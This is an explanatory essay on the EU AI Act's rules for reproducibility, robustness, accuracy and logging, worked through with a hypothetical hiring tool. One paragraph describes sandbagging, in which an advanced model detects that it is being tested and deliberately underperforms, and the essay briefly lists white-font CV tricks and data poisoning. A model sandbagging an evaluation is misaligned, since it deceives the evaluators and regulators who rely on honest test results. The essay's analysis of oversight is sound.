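### Tests that others can repeat

The word "reproducibility" returned to an official EU text in July 2025, in a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Appendix 3.1 of that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign to make their model evaluations rigorous in three respects. An evaluation must be internally valid, meaning that its result is accurate in the test setting, and externally valid, meaning that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. It must also be reproducible,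 meaning that the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check or improve on them.

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, had already proposed these three qualities for evaluations under the Act, along with a fourth, portability, which is not on the Code's list. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code, collected practices that might promote the same three, from an evaluation's design to its final documentation. All three are standard terms in experimental science, so the overlap does not prove that the drafters took their list from RAND.

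The Code requires findings about a model to be reproducible, whereas the White Paper applied that requirement to an AI system's outcomes. Suppose a company asks its model the same dangerous question 1,000 times and gets usable instructions 30 times. An outside laboratory repeats the test and gets them 28 times. Hardly any two answers are worded alike, but the evaluation is reproducible because both teams conclude that the model gives dangerous help about 3% of the time. Requiring reproducible findings avoids most of the problems caused by sampling and rounding. It also suits regulators, who need to know how often a model does something dangerous and have little use for identical wording.

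The change brings the word back to the meaning the experts gave it in 2018, independent confirmation, but the Code is less strict. A company may demonstrate reproducibility through peer review, successful repetition by outsiders, or its use of public tools and technical standards, or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation. These are examples, and the company does not have to provide all of them, so it could meet the commitment without any outsider having repeated its tests. A separate part of the Code calls for independent external evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or when the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The evaluators may run their own tests instead of repeating the company's.

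The information a company can give the AI Office includes the "computational environment". Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this detail matters. If accuracy can vary by up to 9% with the hardware and batch size, a second laboratory needs to know which chips the company used to tell a real disagreement from a rounding effect.

None of this helps the 54 job applicants, because the Code covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a hiring tool is not itself a general-purpose model. Even if the software firm built its tool on a model that the Code covers, the model's developer would not have to include the firm's shortlists in its reproducible evaluations.

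### What repetition reveals about goals

A hiring tool that copies past recruiters' habits could still produce the same results each time it is run, so a legal requirement for matching results would have regulated only engineering quality.

Retraining can reveal more about the cause. If the firm trains ten versions and all ten rank parents low, chance is unlikely to be the cause, and the firm should look at what the versions share, such as the data and the decision to predict past hiring. If only three rank parents low, the result depends on chance differences between training runs. That is a different problem, which the firm might solve by adding the right examples or by testing each version before choosing one.

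There is good evidence that models can get nearly the same test score after learning quite different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested whether the versions recognised that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on that kind of question ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some versions seem to have learned to look for shared words, a shortcut that works well on the standard test. Repeating that test would not have revealed the differences between them.

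The same limit applies to independent teams. University researchers who repeat the software firm's test exactly will only confirm its result. To find the fault, they have to change the test, for instance by adding a three-year childcare gap to an application and checking whether the score changes.

With the most advanced models, repeating a test exactly can make a false result look more convincing. Some models may be able to detect that they are being tested and deliberately perform badly, known as sandbagging. If a model does this reliably, every laboratory that repeats the test will get the same reassuringly low score. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* addresses this in a separate commitment. Under Appendix 3.2, companies must use techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, and their evaluations must match how people are expected to use the model.

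Exact reruns are still valuable to anyone investigating a model's goals. Suppose that, once in 10,000 attempts, a model deletes a file it was told to keep. If the developer can recreate the conditions exactly, down to the seed and the batch, researchers can replay that attempt, change one detail at a time and find out what triggers the deletion. Otherwise, they may have to run the model thousands of times just to see the behaviour again.

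## Robustness

The expert group used the word "robustness" broadly in its guidelines of April 2019. It said developers should build AI systems that "reliably behave as intended" and do little unintended harm, even if conditions change or other people or machines interact with them in a hostile way. Under this heading, it included protection against attacks, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

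Article 15 of the AI Act covers most of the same subjects and will bind sellers of hiring tools from 2 December 2027. But the legislators left out the phrase about behaving as intended, and they listed robustness alongside accuracy and cybersecurity without defining any of the three.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The table summarises the text in the European Commission's online edition.

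| Paragraph | Requirement | Words the Act does not define |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | Appropriate, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, consistently, lifecycle |
| 2 | The Commission encourages work on benchmarks and measurement methods | Benchmark |
| 3 | The instructions state the system's accuracy and the metrics used | Relevant accuracy metrics |
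| 4 | Systems are as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and those that keep learning limit feedback loops | Resilient, error, fault, inconsistency, biased |
| 5 | Systems resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they work | Vulnerability, unauthorised third party |

The most important word in paragraph 1 is "appropriate". An earlier draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required the level to be appropriate "in the light of their intended purpose". The final paragraph omits those words, but Article 8 contains a similar rule for all the high-risk requirements. The software firm therefore has to consider what its hiring tool is for when it chooses a level, but neither article specifies a number. The duty to perform consistently, the Act's closest wording to reproducibility, means the tool has to stay at the chosen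 level.

Paragraph 2 creates a duty only for the Commission, and paragraph 3 requires the firm to state the tool's accuracy but not its robustness. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness that the firm has tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. For example, if the firm knows that the tool misreads applications laid out in two columns, it has to tell the shop chain.

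The main rules on robustness are in paragraph 4. The earlier draft required systems to "be resilient" to errors, which no software maker can promise without limit. The final wording, "as resilient as possible", is more realistic but hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, which requires an "appropriate" level. Suppose a firm could spend another €500,000 to reduce the share of applications its system misreads from 2% to 1%. Paragraph 1 might allow it to stop at 2%, whereas "as resilient as possible" suggests that it should spend the money. No court has yet had to choose between the two standards.

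Some failures may also fall outside the list of "errors, faults or inconsistencies". If the shop chain opens pharmacies and uses the tool to rank pharmacists, the tool may rank them poorly even though nothing has broken and every application is correct. Recital 75 also includes "unexpected situations", which would cover this case, but a recital does not create a legal duty.

Paragraph 4 also says a provider "may" use backups and fail-safe plans, but does not require them. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside set limits. In 2020, Belfield and colleagues wanted rules requiring this for some systems. For the hiring tool, a fail-safe could be as simple as a check that sends an application to a recruiter unscored if the software finds no employment dates in it.

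The last part of paragraph 4 concerns feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants have taken several years out to raise children, and the tool shortlists four of them. The recruiters hire ten people from the shortlist, but none of those four. If the tool then learns from these hires, it becomes even less likely to shortlist applicants with similar career breaks, and after a few rounds it may shortlist none. The earlier draft required providers to address such biased outputs with mitigation measures, and the final text adds that they must eliminate the risk or reduce it as far as possible.

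This rule applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A firm that retrains its tool in-house every year and sends customers a new version might argue that the rule does not apply, although the feedback loop is the same. The rule also does not address the opposite problem of sparse feedback, which the expert group had raised in its 2018 draft.

### A definition engineers can test

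*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases the definition of robustness from the global standards bodies ISO and IEC as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No product could meet this literally. A hiring tool, for example, stops working when its server loses power, so the definition is useful only once somebody has decided which circumstances count.

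A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Mathematicians call a classifier f robust at an input x within distance e if it puts every input within that distance of x in the same category as x. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most e.

For the hiring tool, x could be one person's CV and the answer either "shortlisted" or "not shortlisted". The distance between two versions of a CV could be the number of words replaced with synonyms. The other 999 applications stay the same, so an applicant needs 70 points to be shortlisted.

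One applicant's CV scores 73. Replacing "supervised" with "oversaw" lowers the score by 2 points, and replacing "retail" with "shop" lowers it by 1.5. No other replacement lowers it by more than 1 point, and the effects add up. After any single replacement, the score is still at least 71 and the applicant stays on the shortlist. After both of these replacements, the score is 69.5 and the applicant is no longer on the shortlist. The tool is therefore robust for this CV within a distance of one word but not two. In research on text, the largest distance at which the answer is still safe is called the "maximal safe radius", which here is 1.

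Another applicant with 95 points might stay on the list whatever synonyms they choose. Robustness in this sense depends on both the tool and the particular CV, so the firm needs a way to summarise results across many CVs. It could test every possible replacement of one word with a synonym in all 1,000 applications and find that 940 applicants always get the same result. Most of the other 60 would have scores close to 70. The firm could then report that its tool is 94% robust to one-word changes, but nothing in Article 15 indicates whether 94% is enough.

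A perfect robustness score would not prove much either, because a tool that shortlists the first 100 applicants is completely robust to rewording but useless. Choosing how to measure the difference between two applications also involves judgement, because replacing "manager" with "trainee" changes only one word but ought to change the applicant's score. The firm decides which differences should not matter when it puts words on its list of synonyms.

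Testing every version quickly becomes impractical. If a CV has 20 replaceable words with two synonyms each, there are 40 ways to change one word and 760 ways to change two. Allowing any number of changes gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. At 1,000 versions a second, checking them all would take about 40 days for one applicant.

The firm could instead test a random sample. If the tool rejects all of 1,000 random rewordings of a rejected applicant's CV, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all rewordings would get the applicant onto the shortlist. That is reassuring if people choose their words without thinking about the tool. But 0.3% of the 3.5 billion possible rewordings is about ten million, and an applicant with software that searches for a successful one might find it.

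### Accidents and attacks

The Act covers accidental and deliberate changes in different paragraphs. Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness in paragraph 4 as protection against unintended causes and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 as protection against attacks. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, and call the first natural and the second adversarial. Usage also varies in the legal literature, where a section on misuse in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get round its safeguards.

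The expert group had covered accidents and attacks under one heading. The Act separates them, which is reasonable because engineers can work with averages when they expect accidents but have to consider the worst case when they expect attackers. The two jobs are also usually done by different specialists.

With a hiring tool, though, it can be hard to tell which paragraph applies. An applicant who writes "oversaw" out of habit is an ordinary source of variation. Someone who hides the text of the job advertisement in their CV in white letters, which recruiters can't see but the software reads, is exploiting a weakness. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) includes this trick, called white-fonting, among the attacks that providers should prepare for. Applicants who ask a chatbot to reword their CV to suit the advertisement fall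 between the two. Career advisers have long recommended much the same thing, so it would be odd to treat it as an attack.

The classification could affect what the firm has to do. Under paragraph 4, it must make the tool "as resilient as possible". Under paragraph 5, systems "shall be resilient" against unauthorised third parties, but the technical solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The attacks listed there include slipping false examples into the training data (data poisoning), tampering with a ready-made component (model poisoning) and designing inputs that cause mistakes (adversarial examples).

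Paragraph 5 may also fail to cover insiders. A recruiter might add impressive phrases to a friend's application before the tool scores it. Because the recruiter is authorised to use the tool, they may not be an "unauthorised third party". Punzi and colleagues deal with unusual use by authorised people under paragraph 4 instead. It would usually be safest for the firm to test for a change whatever the motive behind it.

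### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that assessing a system's robustness requires first specifying what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what").

The hiring tool shows why the firm has to specify what should stay stable. Suppose the firm rewords all 1,000 applications, and the tool then drops eight good applicants and adds eight equally good ones. The tool's overall accuracy is robust to the rewording, but its decisions about individual applicants are not. The shop chain may care only about overall accuracy, while each rejected applicant cares about their own result.

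The right measure also depends on which mistakes do most harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children, where it is better to exclude some harmless videos than to show a harmful one. A shop that uses software to detect shoplifters might accept more false alarms in order to catch most of the thieves. (The innocent customers might see this differently.)

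The researchers compare two published studies of medical image software that differ in which changes the software should withstand. Both studies used similar neural networks to detect disease and measured performance in the same way. The team working on kidney cancer tested its software against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The team working on tuberculosis trained its software on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, to see whether it still worked for a different population. Good results on one test would be weak evidence that the same software would do well on the other.

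The changes that matter depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. A text system, for instance, may face typing errors, unfamiliar words or a different writing style, and each needs its own test. Tests for a hiring tool might also cover two-column layouts, scanned documents and translated CVs.

Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose standards in layers. A general standard would set out shared terms and principles for every sector. Standards for particular fields, such as healthcare or hiring, would list the changes that systems there are likely to meet, their causes and ways to deal with them. The European standards bodies would also regularly update a collection of recommended tests, to which companies could add methods and experiences. This collection would point to suitable benchmarks and to regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments where companies can try out a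 system before selling it.

The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had preferred a small number of general standards, with rules for individual sectors only where strictly necessary. It also wanted the general standards to be clear enough to apply to specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues call "hardly feasible". They point out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies allows specifications for particular uses and calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing between them.

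Their proposal would help the software firm, which now has to invent its own list of likely changes. But JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards, has struggled to finish even the general ones, and dozens of sectors would need their own. The collection of tests would also be for information only, so following it would not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard. If the tests did carry legal weight, the standards bodies would need to review each addition carefully, which would slow updates.

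### Choosing a measure of accuracy

The same kinds of choice arise with accuracy, which a company has to measure before it can tell whether the tool maintains it. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's request to the standards bodies explains accuracy as a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed". The Act does not use the word in the statistical sense, the share of correct answers.

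Accuracy can be a very misleading measure. Researchers mention an app that is claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Since melanoma is rare, a program that told everybody they were healthy could achieve a similar score.

Hiring has the same problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well, and the tool puts 35 of them on its shortlist of 100. It has wrongly shortlisted 65 people and rejected 15 good applicants, so 920 of its 1,000 decisions are correct, an accuracy of 92%. A tool that rejected everybody would be wrong only about the 50 good applicants, an accuracy of 95%.

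Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough. The provider first chooses measures, such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of shortlisted people who are good, here 35%, and recall is the share of good people who are shortlisted, here 70%. The provider then decides how to balance them. If the tool shortlisted 200 people and found 45 of the 50 good ones, recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 22.5%. The F1 score, a common measure that combines the two, would drop from 0.47 to 0.36. A firm that looked only at F1 would therefore keep the shorter list, but one more concerned about rejecting good applicants might prefer the longer one.

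Next, the provider chooses the test data, which should resemble the people the tool will be used on. This is hard in hiring because the firm gets no feedback on rejected applicants. It cannot know that there were 50 good ones, so it might use the recruiters' past decisions as the "right" answers.

Finally, someone has to decide how well a system must perform to pass. One option is to compare it with people, but the researchers ask whether it should match the average person or the best. They think the answer may depend on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should perform better than dermatologists, whereas lower performance might be acceptable in software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

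All of these are value judgements as well as technical ones. The Act makes some of them visible, since Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to justify the choice of measures and report accuracy for specific groups of people. But the documentation goes to the authorities on request, and a rejected applicant has no general right to see it.

### The robustness standards

An ISO/IEC series deals specifically with robustness, but only for neural networks. The first part, published in Europe as CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods and sets no requirements. The second, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers formal methods. An engineer might use these to prove, without trying all 3.5 billion combinations of synonyms, that none can change a result, but Tamponi and colleagues caution that such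 proofs depend on restrictive assumptions. ISO has published this part, but it had not become a European standard when Tamponi and colleagues wrote. A draft third part from ISO/IEC covers statistical methods, which include testing samples.

None of these is a harmonised standard under the Act. JTC 21 is supposed to write one, because robustness is a separate item in the Commission's request. In May 2025 the committee had a project called "Accuracy and robustness", the second part of its "AI trustworthiness framework" (CEN-CENELEC). In *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standardisation, advertised for experts to help with this work.

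By July 2026, the second part had become a standard on transparency, and Portail Qualité's list of main projects included nothing on robustness. On 4 August 2026, the German standards body registered two new projects, Part 4 on accuracy (CEN-CENELEC) and Part 5 on robustness (CEN-CENELEC). JTC 21 may be able to reuse its earlier text, but work on the robustness standard formally began less than sixteen months before the rules for hiring tools apply.

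Standards for protection against attacks are further along. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft on cybersecurity for AI, went to public enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It covers adversarial examples and offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. The software firm might therefore have an official method for handling hidden white text before it has one for two-column layouts.

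None of the published descriptions of these documents mentions a numerical threshold for robustness. The criteria in the cybersecurity draft could include thresholds, but a single threshold for every sector is unlikely. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to describe how companies should select and document their measures, but to leave the hard choices to the companies.

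One harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, already seems to have legal effect. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The citation may be why some official sources date the standard to October. The presumption of conformity it creates does not cover robustness.

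### Whether the law should be this vague

The case for vague wording is fairly strong. Article 15 applies to brain scanners, exam marking and hiring tools, and no single number could suit them all. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues criticise much about how companies measure accuracy, but still conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work". Technology also changes faster than legislation. If Parliament had fixed a robustness test in 2021, it would probably have chosen one for systems that predate today's language models. Some engineers may find the article fairly precise. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* calls the draft's wording "much clearer" and closer to what people who build such systems expect.

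On the other hand, vague wording lets providers choose their own tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several that would be relevant to Article 15. A provider could expose a system to extreme loads, monitor whether incoming data have changed, or use "chaos engineering", which means deliberately causing faults to see how the system responds. The hiring tool could pass all of these tests, process 50,000 applications in an hour and keep running after a server failed, yet still lose the employment dates of every applicant who used two columns.

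EU product law is supposed to prevent this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's guide to product rules, essential requirements should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even without a standard. Article 15 probably does not meet this condition. An inspector could fairly object to a tool that misreads a quarter of all CVs, but would have little basis for judging one that misreads 2%.

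The arguments for vagueness mostly concern how well a system must perform, and they are much weaker as reasons not to specify what to test. Any hiring tool will receive applications with different layouts, synonyms, spelling mistakes and file types, just as it would have ten years ago. A list of these variations could bind every seller of hiring tools without setting a required level of performance, and publishing the results would let customers compare products. The proposal for layered standards would allow this. The legislators could not reasonably have put such lists for every sector into the Act, but the standards bodies could write one for hiring.

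### A hiring toolkit that returns the question

Without such a list, a company has to devise its own tests from the article. Punzi and colleagues, some of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, have written a toolkit to help makers of hiring software do this. It divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items with 488 questions.

The law requires an appropriate level of robustness, and the toolkit leaves providers to name the numerical threshold for that level, with the instruction "Justify your decision." Providers should also check whether the EU has approved any benchmarks and, if there are none, explain why they chose their own.

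The researchers could not have supplied a number, because neither the law nor any standard contains one. The software firm might answer that 94% of applicants get the same result after any one-word change, and explain that its recruiters found this acceptable. A competitor might answer 80% and give a similar explanation. An inspector would have no official figure to compare with either answer.

Writing the answers down is still useful. If the firm has committed to 94% and an update lowers the figure to 85%, the inspector can ask why the firm released the update. Many of the questions are also specific. For example, providers have to consider what happens if another company's system fails, who checks that backups work, and how they keep biased results out of later training. A developer who answers such questions honestly will probably find faults they would not have thought of from reading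 Article 15 alone. The researchers leave a systematic trial of the toolkit to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how many faults it finds.

The questions become harder to answer if the hiring tool uses another company's language model. The firm may not know how that company trained or tested the model, and the Act entitles it to less information than the authorities receive. It can reword CVs and watch the scores, but it can't use formal methods on a model whose inner workings are hidden. If the supplier updates the model, all the firm's measurements may immediately be out of date. Punzi and colleagues suggest tracking versions, monitoring for unusual scores and having a fallback, and they see contracts as a way to obtain more information. A small software firm may have little bargaining power with a large AI company, but it remains legally responsible for the tool.

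### What Article 15 governs

The tool that misreads two-column applications is the clearest failure under Article 15, but even here the firm may not find the fault unless it thinks to test different layouts.

The tool that delivers 100 names without scores or reasons could fully comply with Article 15. The firm would have to state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, which would help recruiters a little, but they still could not check an individual decision. A fail-safe that stops the tool automatically would not give a person a way to stop it. The Act covers human oversight in Article 14, not Article 15.

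The answer is less clear for the tool that copies the old recruiters' habits. It passes over parents however their CVs are worded, so it would do well on most robustness tests. The firm could catch the fault by including a career break among the changes that should not affect the score, but paragraph 4 does not require it to.

An authority has a better argument under the accuracy requirement. Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the firm has stated that its tool helps to find the applicants best able to do the job. A high score for predicting past hiring decisions does not show that the tool does this. The authority could therefore argue that the firm has measured the wrong thing and has not shown an appropriate level of accuracy.

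But the firm writes the statement of purpose itself. It could describe the tool as one that "identifies applicants similar to those the company has previously hired". The same test would then measure what the firm says the tool is for, and the tool could meet Article 15 without treating parents any differently.

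## Traceability and logging

If the software firm rewrites its tool's statement of purpose to fit the test results, an inspector may want to know the old wording and how the tool ranked applicants before the change. Traceability is the ability to answer such questions afterwards. Under the AI Act, it relies on documents that describe how a company built a system and logs that the system generates while it runs. The expert group had hoped for more than these records usually provide.

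### From one idea to two duties

In its draft guidelines of December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence advised developers to design systems so that people could trace individual decisions back to the data and ready-made models behind them. In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group said developers should document how they gathered and labelled data, which algorithms they used and what the system decided. These records would let people find out why a decision was wrong and avoid repeating the mistake.

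The trial checklist in the final guidelines went further and suggested documenting what the system would have decided in different cases, for example for other groups of users. For the hiring tool, this means checking whether a rejected parent would have been shortlisted without the career break. A firm that did this for a few dozen applicants would probably have found the tool's main fault.

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper focused on how companies build AI systems. It proposed that they keep records of their training and test data and how they selected them, document their programming and training methods, and, in some justified cases, keep the data sets themselves. These records would let authorities trace and verify problematic decisions. The Commission also hoped that companies would pay attention to the rules earlier if they knew they might have to show their records. But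 the list included no record of what a system does once it is in use, so an inspector could not have learned from these records whether a tool had scored a particular applicant.

The 2021 proposal filled this gap with a separate article on logs, and the final Act also keeps logging separate from documentation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, contains both duties, with documentation in Article 11 and logs in Article 12. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Small companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extends this option to somewhat larger ones. Recital 71, in a copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the algorithms, the data and the training and testing processes among the subjects to cover, and Annex IV adds what the system is designed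 to optimise for.

| | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Event logs (Article 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the provider designed, trained and tested the system | What happened while the system was running |
| Who produces it | The provider's staff | The system, automatically |
| Who keeps it | The provider | The provider or deployer, whichever controls the logs |
| Minimum period | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
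| Hiring tool | "We trained the tool on past hiring decisions" | "Application 0417 scored 41 points" |

### What Article 12 requires

A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its level of traceability must be appropriate to its intended purpose, and the logs must serve three uses.

The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, or may have undergone a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the software firm adapts its tool to rank hospital doctors, for example, the logs should help to show when the change happened. The logs must also help the provider to monitor the system's performance after sale and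 the deployer to monitor it in daily use. The shop chain might notice from the logs that every score has dropped by ten points since the last update.

The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs must record at least when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

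Suppose the police compare faces in a railway station with photographs of 500 wanted people, and the system wrongly matches a passer-by. An investigator can use the log to look up the image, the database and the officers who confirmed the match. But the minimum list of what must be logged doesn't include faces that produced no match, so the log may not help anyone find out how many wanted people the system missed. This limit is reasonable because a complete log would contain the face of everybody who walked through the station.

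Sellers of hiring tools have no such list. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Its own suggestions include monitoring whether incoming data have changed, giving each data set a unique identifier, and numbering each training run so that engineers can later reconstruct how they produced a model. Training records arguably belong in the technical documentation instead. Linking them to the logs still makes sense, because a log entry that names version 3.2 of the tool is much more useful if somebody can find out how the firm made that version.

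### How the wording changed after 2021

The 2021 proposal required the logging capabilities to ensure an appropriate level of traceability throughout the system's lifecycle. The final text requires them to enable the recording of events relevant to the three listed uses, "in order to ensure" that level of traceability. This small change could matter in a dispute. Under the earlier wording, an authority could have objected simply that nobody could trace what a system had done. Now the provider can reply that its system recorded everything relevant to the three uses, which do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. A court might still interpret the article more broadly, since traceability remains its stated aim.

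The proposal also required logging capabilities to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the legislators removed this requirement. It fitted badly with the rest of the Act, where following a standard is optional, and it would have been awkward to enforce without a finished standard on logging.

Under the proposal, logs were meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support the provider's monitoring after sale. During the negotiations, the legislators added a third use, the deployer's own monitoring. Algolia's *Article 12*, a copy of an intermediate version, already has all three uses in their final form. The list of what biometric systems must log hardly changed between 2021 and 2024.

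The proposal required providers and deployers to keep logs for an "appropriate" period but set no minimum. The final Act sets a minimum of six months, in Article 19 for providers and Article 26 for deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If the hiring tool runs on the software firm's servers, the duty will fall mostly on the firm, but if the shop chain installs the tool on its own computers, the chain has to keep the logs.

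Six months may be too short a time to keep a hiring tool's logs. Suppose the tool ranks 1,000 applicants in March 2028, and the logs are deleted in September. In December, a trade union notices that the chain has hired hardly any parents returning to work. An inspector can still learn from the technical documentation that the firm trained the tool on past hiring decisions, but can no longer look up how it ranked the March applicants. An authority could argue that an "appropriate" period for a hiring tool is longer than six months, but that would not recover the deleted logs.

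Keeping all logs for ten years would cause a different problem, because logs about job applicants contain personal data. The GDPR generally forbids organisations from keeping such data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. A firm worried about data protection fines therefore has a reason to delete its logs as soon as the AI Act allows.

### Two standards for one article

JTC 21 is dividing the details of logging between two documents. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content, while the European standard EN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. This division follows the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991.

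ISO/IEC 24970 is meant for all kinds of AI systems worldwide. Its November 2025 draft, listed by iTeh Standards, sorts the events that trigger a log entry into three groups. The first group comes from normal operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request. The second comes from automatic monitoring, such as the detection of bias or a change in the model's behaviour. The third comes from human intervention. The company chooses which events to log based on risk, and its technical documentation has to explain and justify the criteria. It also has to specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory.

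According to *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, under the draft companies should also store only legally required logs long term, and outsiders may see logs only if they have permission and can keep them secure.

The CEN-CENELEC draft of EN 18229-1 is organised around the Act. Its table of contents lists separate clauses on events that may signal a risk, events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for monitoring after sale and events that help deployers. Another clause, on remote biometric identification, closely follows the Act's list.

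A company that wants a presumption of conformity cannot use the draft European standard alone, because the draft includes parts of ISO/IEC 24970, the quality management standard and the draft risk management standard as requirements. A software firm would need the risk management standard to work out which situations are dangerous enough to log, and JTC 21 has not finished it.

The CEN-CENELEC draft generally defines traceability as the ability to trace a system and its history, including how people specified, developed and tested it. That is close to what the expert group wanted. But a note gives the word a narrower meaning for Article 12. There, it means being able to reconstruct enough of how the system functioned from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that it was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose.

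The hiring tool that copies old recruiters' habits would pass both checks, because it is the same version the firm sold and the chain uses it to shortlist applicants, as the firm intended. The expert group wanted to know why a decision was wrong, whereas this definition mainly concerns whether the customer still has the product that the provider assessed. Knowing that is important in product-safety law but would be of little use to a rejected parent.

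The draft's retention requirement is stricter than the Act's six-month minimum. If harm from a dangerous situation is irreversible, the provider must make sure that logs last until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. This arguably applies to hiring, because a rejected applicant usually cannot get the same job later. But the provider, here the software firm, makes the first assessment and might regard a rejection as reversible because the applicant can apply elsewhere.

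Neither standard is finished. ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final draft stage in spring 2026, and EN 18229-1 is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then took six months to review and cite it, the software firm would gain a presumption of conformity two days before the rules for hiring tools apply.

### Two entries from the hiring tool

The ISO draft lists five possible parts of a log entry: the time, the source, the type of event, the data and the severity. The table applies them to two imaginary applicants, Ana and Ben. Ana, from the first section, ranks 400th instead of 40th because the tool misreads her two-column CV. Ben took three years out to raise his children. The tool shortlists applicants who score at least 70.

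| Part of the entry | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:12:07 | 14 March 2028, 09:12:07 |
| Source | Ranking component, version 3.2 | Ranking component, version 3.2 |
| Event | Application ranked | Application ranked |
| Data | Application 0417; employment dates: none found; score 41; rank 400; not shortlisted | Application 0418; employment dates: found for four jobs; score 66; rank 160; not shortlisted |
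| Severity | Warning | Information |

An investigator who has only these entries can answer some questions about the two rejections.

| Question | Answer from the entries | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| When did the tool rank them, and which version did the firm use? | 14 March 2028, version 3.2 | Nothing |
| Why did Ana rank 400th? | Probably because the tool found no employment dates | Her CV, to check that it contained dates |
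| Why did Ben score 66? | Unknown | His application and a working copy of version 3.2 |
| Does the tool generally rank parents low? | Unknown | Many more entries, and a way to identify people with career breaks |
| Did a recruiter open either application? | Unknown | Entries that record what recruiters do |
| What did the firm train the tool to predict? | Unknown | The technical documentation |
| Would Ben have been good at the job? | Unknown | Evidence that nobody has, because the chain did not hire him |

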